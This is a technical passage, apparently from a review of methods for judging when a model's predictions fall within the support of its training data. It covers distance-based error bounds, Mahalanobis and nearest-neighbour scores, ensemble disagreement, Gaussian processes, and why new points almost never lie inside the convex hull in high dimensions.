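The main argument for a distance test is that closeness to known data limits how wrong a model can be. This limit applies to each input separately, unlike a relationship between density and average error.

### An error bound from distance

Let E(x) be the model's error at x, the difference between the true value and the prediction. A Lipschitz constant of E is a number L such that the errors at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. If a training point x₀ lies at distance r from x and the error there is at most e in size, then

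|E(x)| ≤ |E(x₀)| + |E(x) − E(x₀)| ≤ e + L·r.

A user who can tolerate an error of τ can therefore accept every input within (τ − e)/L of a training point. The threshold depends on what the prediction is for, not on a convention such as 95%. King and Zeng's theorem about two models has the same form but uses the sum of their slopes. The slope of the error can be much smaller than that sum, because a good model rises and falls with the true function.

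L has to limit the slope of the error all the way out to the query. The straight line from the first section has an error of 0.11 at x = 0.4, where its data end. Between 0 and 0.4, the slope of the error never exceeds 1.6, and using L = 1.6 gives a bound of 0.11 + 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.43 at x = 0.6. The actual error there is 0.59, because the slope has grown to 3.2 by that point. Using L = 3.2 gives a bound of 0.75, which is above the actual error.

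Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply the bound to robots. Their model predicts a robot's next state from its current state and the control signal. They trust the model inside balls of radius r around the training points, leaving out training points that the model fits badly. Throughout this domain the error is at most

ε = e + L·b,

where e is the largest training error in the domain and b is the greatest distance from any point in it to the nearest training point.

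To estimate L, they draw many random pairs of points in the domain, divide the change in error by the distance for each pair, and keep the largest ratio. This ratio is usually too low because the sample is unlikely to include the steepest pair. They therefore repeat the procedure and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the resulting maxima. This distribution is a standard model for the maximum of a quantity that has an upper limit. Their estimate is the fitted upper limit plus a safety margin. In the limit of many pairs, the estimate is at least L with a probability the user chooses, which they set to 97.5%. With finitely many pairs, the sample can still miss a narrow region where the error changes steeply. The system must also be deterministic, because two different outcomes for the same input would imply an infinite slope.

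The robot's planner allows for an error of up to ε at each step by keeping every planned state and control within r − ε of a training point, so that the real robot also stays in the domain. For a simulated four-rotor drone, L was about 0.22 and ε was 0.134. In 100 trials with a controller that corrected each step, the drone never strayed more than about 0.01 from its plan. With a planner that ignored the domain, the drone's maximum deviation from its plan averaged 10.6. That planner also skipped a check on whether the controls can correct a deviation, which may explain part of the difference.

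### The cost of staying close everywhere

The bound is useful only if training points are near. Suppose every point in a ball of radius 1 must have a training point within 0.1 of it. Balls of radius 0.1 around the training points must then cover the large ball. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so each small ball covers at most 0.1^d of the large one, and covering all of it takes at least 10^d training points. That is 1,000 points in three dimensions. The 100-dimensional test case needs at least 10^100 training points and has 50,000.

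The drone has six state variables and six controls, and Knuth and colleagues trained its model on 9 million points. By the same volume argument, balls around those points need a radius of at least about 0.32 to fill the sampled region. Halving that radius would multiply the number of points needed by 2^12, to about 37 billion.

Fewer points are needed when the data occupy only a thin part of the space. The number then depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is how many variables it takes to describe the data locally. A task may also require data from only a small region. For a robot arm with seven joints, Knuth and colleagues used 2,475 points recorded along and around an expert's movements. These were enough because the planner stayed close to those movements. The arm never strayed more than 0.038 from its plan, which was within the bound of 0.111.

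### Distance from the mean

It takes much less data to measure distance from the centre of the data than to cover the space. The Mahalanobis distance D does this in units of the data's own spread:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this means dividing each deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them.

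When coordinates are correlated, the distance also depends on the direction of the deviation. Suppose acidity and pH in the wine data had a correlation of −0.9. A wine two standard deviations above average in acidity and two below in pH would have D = 2.1. A wine two standard deviations above average in both would have D = 8.9, although each value is just as common on its own. Shi and colleagues used this distance to constrain an optimizer, as they did with distance to the nearest neighbours.

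If the data are Gaussian, D² is a sum of d independent squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. 95% of draws have D² below 3.84 in one dimension, 5.99 in two and 124.3 in 100, so the thresholds for D are 1.96, 2.45 and 11.15. For Gaussian data, thresholding D is the same as the density test from the previous section, because the density depends only on D. For other data, the threshold should again come from held-out points.

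Mahalanobis distance also has a meaning for prediction. In linear regression, noise in the measurements with variance σ² gives the prediction at x a variance of σ²·h(x), where h is the leverage. For n training points and a model with an intercept,

h(x) = 1/n + D(x)²/(n − 1),

if Σ is the sample covariance with divisor n − 1. The first term comes from uncertainty about the average measurement. The second comes from uncertainty about the slopes, which matters more farther from the mean. Limiting D is therefore the same as limiting how much noise affects the prediction.

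The appropriate limit depends on the amount of data. At D = 11.15 in the test case, 50,000 points give a leverage of 0.0025, so the noise shifts the prediction by about 5% of σ. With 200 points, the leverage is 0.63 and the shift is about 79% of σ. All this assumes that the true relationship is linear, in which case predictions are most accurate at the mean of the data, even if there are no training points near it.

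An empty centre is a problem if the relationship is not linear. For the ring of radius 1, every training point has D = 1.4 and the centre has D = 0, so the Mahalanobis test ranks the centre as the most familiar input.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The alternative is to measure the distance to the k-th nearest training point. This test can reject the centre of the ring because the centre is 1 unit from all the data, while neighbouring points among the 12 evenly spaced ones used earlier are 0.52 apart.

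The choice of k determines how many training records must be near an input for it to count as familiar. With training points 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, the input 8.5 is 0.5 from its nearest and second-nearest neighbours but 6.5 from its third, so it looks familiar for k = 2 but not for k = 3. With k = 1, a single bad record makes the inputs near it acceptable, but a large k can reject a small group of valid records.

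Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet images, the best k fell to 10. This suggests choosing k in proportion to the size of the training set.

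The test is closely related to density estimation. If the k-th neighbour is at distance r, then k of the n points lie in a ball whose volume is proportional to r^d, so the estimated density is proportional to k/(n·r^d) and falls as r grows. The ball widens where data are sparse, unlike the kernel estimator's fixed bandwidth.

### When all distances look alike

Both distance tests accept the origin in the 100-dimensional test case, as the hull and density tests do. The origin's Mahalanobis distance is 0, and its nearest training point is about 7.2 units away, whereas a new draw is about 10.6 units from its nearest training point.

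The Lipschitz bound supports this ranking, since it is e + 7.2L at the origin and e + 10.6L for fresh draws. But the user can measure the model's accuracy on fresh draws by using held-out points, and that accuracy may be far better than the bound implies, while no such measurement exists for the origin.

These distances are long because in high dimensions almost all points are far apart, and by nearly the same distance. The squared distance between two draws is a sum of 100 terms, so its fluctuations largely average out. Two draws are typically 14.1 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. The farthest training point is about 17.8 units from a fresh draw, only 1.7 times as far as the nearest. In two dimensions, the farthest of 50,000 points would be several hundred times as far as the nearest.

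This concentration makes a large deviation in a single coordinate hard to detect. If one coordinate of an ordinary draw is changed to 5, which it would reach less than once in a million draws, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 99 + 25 = 124. That is just below the threshold of 124.3, so the test accepts the altered draw about half the time. The simple box, which ends near 4.2 in each coordinate, almost always rejects it.

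High dimensions also produce hubs, training points that are the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. The squared distance from a training point to a fresh draw averages 100 plus the training point's squared length. This average is about 200 for a typical training point but only 151 for the shortest. The shortest point is the nearest neighbour of more than 100 times as many fresh draws as the average training point. If it were a faulty record, it would make many unrelated inputs look slightly more familiar. A larger k reduces the influence of any one point.

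Both effects are weaker in data with a lower intrinsic dimension.

### From raw inputs to learned features

Distance is informative only if it reflects how alike inputs are. For images, distance between raw pixels often does not. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white. The distance between the two pictures is as large as it can be, but a viewer sees the same pattern.

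Researchers therefore began to measure distances between features, the numbers a trained network computes from an input before its final layer turns them into class scores. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes. They scored each input by the Mahalanobis distance from its feature vector to the closest class mean.

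If each class had Gaussian features with the same covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the form that an ordinary classifier's final layer computes. Some researchers concluded from this that trained features might be Gaussian. But other distributions lead to the same form, and Sun and colleagues found that their own networks' features failed a statistical test of normality.

The early results were still strong. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, Lee and colleagues' method had a false-positive rate of 9.1% on foreign pictures of scenes, against 54.4% for ODIN, the best earlier method. Much of the gain came from combining several layers and slightly altering each input before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the foreign data, the distance in the final features alone had a false-positive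 rate of 45.5%, against 13.5% for ODIN. Adding both steps lowered the rate to 3.6%.

*Igeood* (2022), which proposes another geometric score, notes that the covariance matrix of the features often has no inverse, so a pseudo-inverse has to be used instead. This happens when the training features do not vary in some directions. The pseudo-inverse gives those directions zero weight, so an input that differs from the training data only in those directions receives no penalty, even though no training input ever varied that way.

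Sun and colleagues avoided the Gaussian assumption by using nearest-neighbour distances. They first divided each feature vector by its length, which lowered the false-positive rate on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Images from outside the training distribution tended to have shorter feature vectors, and a short vector is relatively close to all the others, just as the origin is in the test case.

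*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) made the same change to the Mahalanobis distance, dividing features by their length, and tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers. If the features of a class were Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length, for the same reason that draws in the test case all have a length near 10. In many networks the lengths varied far more than that, and inputs with short features were judged familiar regardless of their content. For one such network, dividing by length reduced the false-positive rate from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of images screened to exclude ImageNet classes. In networks whose feature lengths were already about as uniform as expected, the change made little difference or slightly worsened the result.

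The table gives average false-positive rates at 95% acceptance. The nearest-neighbour tests all use features divided by their length.

| Experiment | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, divided by length | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one network | 37.9% | not tested | 29.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet, one network | 87.4% | not tested | 54.7% |
| Müller and Hein, ImageNet, 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |

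The two groups rank the original Mahalanobis score and nearest neighbours in opposite orders. They used different networks and partly different foreign images, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general. Detection is also far from reliable, since even the best of the 44 networks accepted 18.4% of the foreign images on NINCO.

### Foreign inputs with familiar features

A network trained to classify can discard anything that does not help it separate the training classes. Suppose an input has two coordinates, the second is always near 0 in the training data, and the network learns to use only the first. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) then have identical features. Every test based on those features gives them the same score, so no threshold can separate them. This problem is called feature collapse.

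Mapping (1, 0) and (1, 50) to the same features also undermines the Lipschitz bound. If the true values at these points differ, the errors differ while the distance between the features is zero, so no finite L exists. A bound in feature space requires the true function to depend on the input only through the features. If the second coordinate never varies in the training data, the data can't be used to check this.

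Müller and Hein describe a milder case. Images of a single colour produce weak activity in many networks, so their feature vectors are short and the original Mahalanobis score accepts them. One network accepted more than 10% of the images in 14 of 17 synthetic sets. Dividing each feature vector by its length reduced this to none of the 17. This worked because the vectors still pointed in a different direction from those of familiar images, whereas rescaling cannot separate identical vectors.

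Another remedy is to train the network so that it preserves distances. Many networks have layers that add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, the distance between two outputs of such a layer is at least 1 − c times the distance between the inputs. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten layers with c = 0.9 could still shrink a distance by a factor of 10 billion. It also doesn't cover layers that reduce the number of coordinates, which must give some different inputs the same output.

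Raw inputs are preferable when there are few coordinates and each has a known meaning, as in a chemical process. Images need features, but a feature-based test can miss any change that the network's features don't capture.

### A current use in chemistry

Chemists have a third option, which is to design the distance by hand. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Goswami, 2026) describes searches for the arrangements of atoms through which a reaction passes. Calculating the energy of one arrangement can take minutes to hours, so the search fits a Gaussian process to the calculations made so far, and an optimizer moves the atoms on this surrogate. The surrogate relies on nearby calculations and returns to a constant value far from them, which tends to create a false minimum that traps the search.

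To prevent this, the algorithm measures how far a proposed arrangement is from the nearest one already calculated. An early version used the largest change in the logarithm of the distance between any two atoms. Stretching a pair from 1 to 1.1 ångströms then counts the same as stretching it from 3 to 3.3. But if three hydrogen atoms rotate into one another's places, this measure is large even though the molecule is physically the same. A later version first matches atoms of the same element across the two arrangements so that they move as little as possible. It then averages the movement for each element and uses the largest average.

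The permitted distance grows with the number of calculations, up to a ceiling that is lower for larger molecules. If a step goes too far, the algorithm shortens it to the limit and calculates the true energy there. Goswami also describes a version that calculates the energy at the rejected arrangement instead. In both versions, the algorithm adds the result to its training data, which extends the region where the model's predictions can be trusted. An engineer with a fixed dataset can't do this.

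A separate rule prevents atoms from getting too close together, since an arrangement can pass the distance test and still be physically impossible. The distance limit and changes to how the surrogate is fitted together reduced failed searches from about 12% to 2% on more than 500 reactions. The effect of the limit alone is unknown.

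## The view that support is where several models agree

An ensemble test uses how closely the predictions of several models, together called an ensemble, agree at an input, whereas the hull, density and distance tests use the input's position. If all the models that fit the data well make nearly the same prediction at an input, the data determine the answer there, even if no training point is near. If their predictions differ, the data are consistent with more than one answer.

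An ensemble test avoids some needless rejections. The hull test was too cautious in the earlier case of a straight line known from two exact measurements. All the fitted lines coincide in that case, so an ensemble test accepts every input. Irrelevant coordinates also affect an ensemble test less. If an outcome depends on only three of 100 coordinates, an unusual value in one of the other 97 makes an input look distant, but models that have learned to ignore that coordinate still agree.

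### Three curves through the same data

Suppose an engineer has measured the function 4x(1 − x) from the first section only at x = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Every curve of the form

4x(1 − x) + c·x(x − 0.2)(x − 0.4)

passes through all three measurements, because the added term is zero at each of them. Taking c = 5, 0 and −5 gives three models that fit the data perfectly.

| x | c = 5 | c = 0 | c = −5 | Standard deviation |
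|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.84 | 0.855 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0 | −2.40 | 1.96 |

An optimizer that used only the first model would return x = 1, where the three models disagree most. If the engineer tolerates a standard deviation of 0.05, the test accepts designs up to about x = 0.49. But doubling c would double every standard deviation in the table, so the result depends on which alternative models she considers.

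### Separating disagreement from noise

Real measurements are noisy, and noise also makes predictions uncertain. Suppose each of M models predicts both a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x). If μ*(x) is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

(1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ*(x))².

The first term estimates the noise in the data, and the second is the disagreement, which is the only one of the two that is a support score. For example, three models might predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 at a familiar input, each with a noise variance of 4. The total variance is about 4.01, but the disagreement is only 0.007. At an unfamiliar input, they might predict 0, 2 and 4, each with a noise variance of 1. The total variance is then lower, at 3.67, even though the disagreement is higher, at 2.67.

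The same distinction applies to classifiers. If two models both give a class a probability of 50%, they agree that the input is ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, they disagree, although the average is still 50%. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) therefore scores an input by the distance between two models' probabilities, averaged over all pairs of models.

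### Gaussian processes as the exact case

A Gaussian process replaces the handful of models with a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs should vary together. After n measurements with noise variance σ², the variance across the remaining plausible functions at x is exactly

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x),

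where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training points, and K holds those between the training points themselves. For a fixed kernel, the measured values do not affect this variance.

A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), where the user sets or fits the length scale ℓ. With one noiseless training point at distance r, the variance is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²). This is 0.22 at half a length scale, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two, and it never exceeds 1. The score is therefore a distance test, with distance measured in length scales. If each coordinate has its own length scale, fitting can assign long ones to coordinates that hardly affect the prediction.

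The test depends on the kernel. For linear functions with a very broad prior, the variance is σ² times the leverage from the previous section, so in the 100-dimensional case the test accepts the origin most readily. With a squared exponential kernel and length scale ℓ = 1, the variance is almost exactly 1 both at the origin and at a typical new draw, because no training point is within several length scales of either. The test then cannot distinguish a typical draw from an input a million units away.

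The calculation is exact only for the chosen kernel, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training points. It can work well when the training set is small enough. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compares several kinds of model trained on one side of an input region and tested on the other. An exact Gaussian process modelled the uncertainty best. An ensemble of neural networks came second but was overconfident at the border of the data.

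### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) made ensembles a standard method for neural networks with *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained five networks on the same full dataset, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. This was enough to produce different functions, because training can end at many solutions that fit about equally well. Giving each network its own resample of the data made the results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

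In one experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Adding networks made their average prediction much less certain on letters, while it stayed confident on digits. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The average prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the networks disagree, so disagreement may not explain the whole effect.

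### How well disagreement tracks error

Ensembles still do well at detecting images from a clearly different source. In a benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network at this task, but had no clear advantage in deciding which predictions to trust.

Much recent evidence on individual errors comes from chemistry, where models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and researchers can check the predictions with a slow quantum calculation. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built four ensembles of 100 models each for carbon. They varied the training data in one ensemble, the starting weights in another, the active network nodes in a third, and the stage of training at which they saved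 the model in the fourth. They then stretched and compressed crystals of graphene, graphite and diamond beyond the range of the training data.

In all four ensembles, the spread rose at first but more slowly than the error. Farther out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For diamond, most of the correct energies lay more than one standard deviation from the average prediction. The models predicted that the energy would stay nearly flat as the crystal stretched, when it should have risen. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that disagreement can signal that a model has started to extrapolate, but not how far.

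Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested four networks on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between the spread of the networks' predictions and their error was 0.229, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Calling the half of the molecules with the lowest spread reliable was correct 57.6% of the time, against 60% for calling every molecule reliable. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because calling a random half reliable would be correct only 50% of the time. A small classifier they trained on the model's actual errors was correct 71.6% of the time.

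Results also vary between tasks. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) measured the rank correlation between ensemble variance and squared error at increasing distribution shift. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.09 at the largest shift. In another environment, it rose from 0.60 to 0.85.

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tested both disagreement and distance. To save computation, they measured disagreement with a shallow ensemble, in which several small output networks share the features of one large network. On familiar materials, disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.64, against 0.26 for distance to the nearest neighbours in the same features. On seven datasets of molecules attached to surfaces, the correlation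 was negative on four for disagreement and three for distance, meaning that predictions with lower scores tended to have larger errors. With a better underlying network and more training data, each score had a negative correlation on only one dataset.

Agreement can be more informative about a whole dataset than about a single input. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) showed that the rate at which pairs of networks agree can predict their accuracy on shifted data without labels. But *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that this relationship doesn't hold under every kind of shift.

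### Errors that all the models share

The main objection to the view is that models can agree and all be wrong. If f(x) is the true value, each prediction can be written as

μₘ(x) = f(x) + b(x) + eₘ(x),

where b is the average error of all the models and eₘ is the remaining deviation of model m. The disagreement is the average of eₘ². The shared error b cancels when we subtract the average prediction, so it can be arbitrarily large without affecting the score.

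The straight line from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 past designs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and we fit many lines, each to a different resample of them. At x = 1 the lines predict about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the true value is 0. Collecting 100 times as much data from the same range would cut the standard deviation to 0.0013 and leave the error at 2.5. Including the curves with c = 5 and −5 in the ensemble would have revealed the problem, but an ensemble of straight lines excludes them.

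Neural networks can represent far more functions than straight lines can, but they also share errors. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) found that when networks were too small for the task, their disagreement did not reflect their errors even within the training distribution. This matters for planners that penalise disagreement, which a later section covers. Larger networks can instead converge to nearly the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in ensembles of graph neural networks, whose members barely disagreed despite independent random starts.

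More training data can make the test worse at detecting foreign inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that as training data increased, detection based on uncertainty over models declined towards the performance of a single model, because the range of plausible models narrowed.

Even independently developed models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was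 correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Shared errors can also come from the training values. *Errors that matter* (2026) points out that models of atoms usually learn from approximate quantum calculations, whose errors are often the main reason that predictions differ from experiments. Disagreement among models trained on the same approximation cannot measure these errors. The paper therefore uses an ensemble trained on several approximations and calibrated against experimental data.

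### Confidence far from the data

For classifiers, agreement can increase with distance from the training data. ReLU networks, a common type, compute functions made of flat pieces joined at kinks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, moving an input outward in almost any direction makes a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approach 100%.

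The network is linear on each of finitely many regions of input space. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the result eventually enters one region and stays there. Each class score is then a linear function of α, so the gap between the two highest scores normally grows linearly with α. If there are two classes and the gap is 0.5α, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5α)), which is 0.993 at α = 10 and above 0.9999 at α = 20.

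An ensemble helps detect inputs outside the training data only if its members confidently predict different classes there. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes centred at 1 and −1, every reasonable classifier learns that larger x favours the first class. At x = 10 they all give that class a probability close to 1, so they barely disagree, even though the training data end far below 10.

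When ReLU networks predict a number instead, their disagreement normally grows without limit, because far out the difference between two networks' outputs is also a linear function of α. The carbon networks of Kurniawan and colleagues used units with bounded outputs, which could explain why the spread levelled off. But those units were also at their limits near the training data, so bounded outputs cannot be the full explanation.

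The theorem assumes inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues also show that a classifier built from bumps around the training points, like those of the kernel estimator, gives nearly equal class probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) achieves a similar effect in ReLU networks by adding an extra class whose score dominates far from the data.

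### Making the models differ

One way to address shared errors is to train the models to differ. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes Agree to Disagree, a method that trains models to fit the labelled data while disagreeing on a separate set of unlabelled foreign inputs. These inputs are not always available, and they influence where the models will disagree later. Training models too strongly to differ also makes them disagree on familiar inputs, which causes more false alarms.

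*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers and found that encouraging large networks to differ often made the ensemble perform worse. Combining models that already differ avoids some of this loss. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combined eleven separately developed models of atoms and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the spread of their predictions and the error on a large test set. One model's built-in confidence score reached the same correlation with error, although errors at a given confidence level could differ by a factor of 100.

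A more direct approach is to search for the model that fits the training data but disagrees most with the current one on the new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg used this disagreement to bound the error on new data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that the bound can fail if the search misses the model that disagrees most, and that a poor search makes the bound look better.

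Randomized priors keep models apart where data are missing. Each model has the form

fₘ(x) = gₘ(x) + α·pₘ(x),

where pₘ is a random network that stays fixed, α sets its scale, and training adjusts only gₘ. Near the data, gₘ learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere it has no reason to do so, and the models differ.

This can help with the coordinate that never varies in the training data, which caused feature collapse in the previous section. Suppose the models are linear and the second coordinate is always 0 in training. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks unused weights towards zero, so ordinary models all ignore that coordinate and agree at (1, 50). If α = 1 and the fixed random slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions there have a standard deviation of about 5.

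*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that this method significantly outperformed ensembles without priors. According to *Scalable Bayesian optimization with high-dimensional outputs using randomized prior networks* (2023), the proof that the method recovers the correct distribution over models assumes linear models with Gaussian noise. The user also has to choose α, and a larger value makes the test stricter far from the data.

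Distance-aware networks address the problem in a single model. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) combines distance-preserving layers, like those in the previous section, with an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer. The variance then grows with distance from the training data, measured in the network's feature space. This prevents certainty from growing with distance, but the test again depends on distance. It also can't detect an error near the training data caused by a wrong assumption about the function.

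## Whether new points ever fall inside the convex hull

A support test should accept most new points that come from the same source as the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the convex hull fails this requirement because, above about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies in the hull of any dataset that present computers can handle. If so, every model used on such data, including the very accurate ones, is extrapolating, in the sense of predicting outside the hull.

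### The experiments

One experiment used 500,000 trials on artificial Gaussian data to estimate the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points. The number of training points needed to keep this chance constant grew exponentially with the dimension.

They then cut a small patch from the centre of every image in CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured what share of the test patches lay in the hull of the training patches. This share fell exponentially as the patches grew, and became negligible while they were still far smaller than the full images. The largest patches had 147 coordinates, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

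If a test image is outside the convex hull of the training images on its central patch, it is also outside on any larger patch that contains the central one, including the whole image. This is because any weighted average of the training images that matches the test image at every pixel of the larger patch also matches it on the central patch.

In the last experiment, Balestriero and colleagues used 512 features of each image instead of its pixels. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the features at random and measured the share of test points inside the hull. The features came from a trained network, the same network before training, or a random linear projection of the pixels. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

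| Features used | Random projection | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–89% | 88–94% | 90–95% |
| 20 | 12–48% | 21–30% | 21–52% |
| 30 | 0–22% | 0–3% | 0–14% |

The number of features mattered far more than where they came from. With all 512 features, the share inside can only be lower still.

### Why curved data do not help

The required number of training points depends on the data's affine dimension, which is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds the data. Having far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels therefore does not by itself exempt images from this problem. Balestriero and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with two more artificial datasets. In the first, the points lay along a single bent curve that ran through all the coordinates. The intrinsic dimension was 1, but the required number of training points still grew exponentially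 with the number of coordinates. In the second, the points were Gaussian within a flat four-dimensional subspace, and adding more coordinates around that subspace did not change the required number.

This is because the hull consists of weighted averages of the training points. Averages of points in a flat subspace stay in it, so the extra coordinates impose no further conditions, but averages of points on a curve generally fall off the curve. On the ring of clock times from an earlier section, the average of two different times lies inside the ring. A time of day that is missing from the training data is therefore outside the hull, even if the data contain a million other times.

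The same thing happens with yes-or-no data. If every coordinate is 0 or 1, each record is a corner of a cube, and no corner is an average of other corners, so every new combination of answers is outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues used the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions to test eight popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in the plane. Many corners appeared to lie among the others in the drawings, so such drawings are poor evidence that a model interpolates.

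### Why a fresh draw lies outside

The reason is clearest in the 100-dimensional test case. A new draw x lies at distance r from the origin, and the plane through x perpendicular to the line from the origin to x bounds a half-space on the side away from the origin. If x is a weighted average of training points, at least one of them must lie in that half-space or on the plane, because otherwise every weighted average would lie on the origin's side of the plane.

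A training point's position along the line from the origin to x follows a standard normal distribution. It reaches the half-space with probability Φ(−r), where Φ(−r) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −r. The chance that at least one of N training points does so is at most N times as large:

P(x is in the hull) ≤ N·Φ(−r).

For r = 10, Φ(−10) is about 7.6 × 10^(−24), so with N = 50,000 the bound is about 4 × 10^(−19). The 50,000 points extend only about 4.2 units from the origin in any direction chosen without looking at the training data. The new draw is 10 units out in its own direction, almost 6 units beyond them.

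Some draws are shorter than 10 and are more likely to fall inside the hull. Averaging the bound over all lengths gives about 2.5 × 10^(−12), so fewer than one draw in 400 billion would fall inside.

The argument works for any distribution if we replace Φ(−r) with the half-space depth of x, also called Tukey depth. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) defines this as the smallest probability of any half-space containing x. The depth is near 0 at the edge of the data and 1/2 at the centre of a Gaussian. *Random polytopes and the wet part for arbitrary probability distributions* (Bárány, Fradelizi and colleagues, 2020) gives the slightly sharper form of the bound, which is that a point of depth t lies outside the hull of N draws with probability at least (1 − t)^N.

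### How much data it would take

A typical draw in d dimensions has length about √d, and Φ(−√d) is roughly e^(−d/2)/√(2πd). The bound therefore stays small until N is at least on the order of e^(d/2). *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) recovers a result of Pivovarov that confirms this rate. For any small ε, the chance that a new draw falls inside the hull tends to 0 as d grows if N is below e^((1/2 − ε)d), and to 1 if N is above e^((1/2 + ε)d).

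| Dimensions | e^(d/2) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 148 |
| 20 | 22,000 |
| 30 | 3.3 million |
| 100 | 5 × 10^21 |

These values fit the feature experiment fairly well. Its training sets had 50,000 images, or a million for ImageNet, and both sizes are far above the threshold in 10 dimensions and below it in 30. But the change around the threshold is gradual in so few dimensions. A million points is about 45 times the threshold in 20 dimensions, yet fewer than half of the ImageNet test points were inside the hull.

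The convex hull of N points can contain new draws in up to roughly 2·ln N dimensions, which is about 22 dimensions for 50,000 points. Doubling the data adds only 1.4 more. King and Zeng's test was informative partly because their records had few variables.

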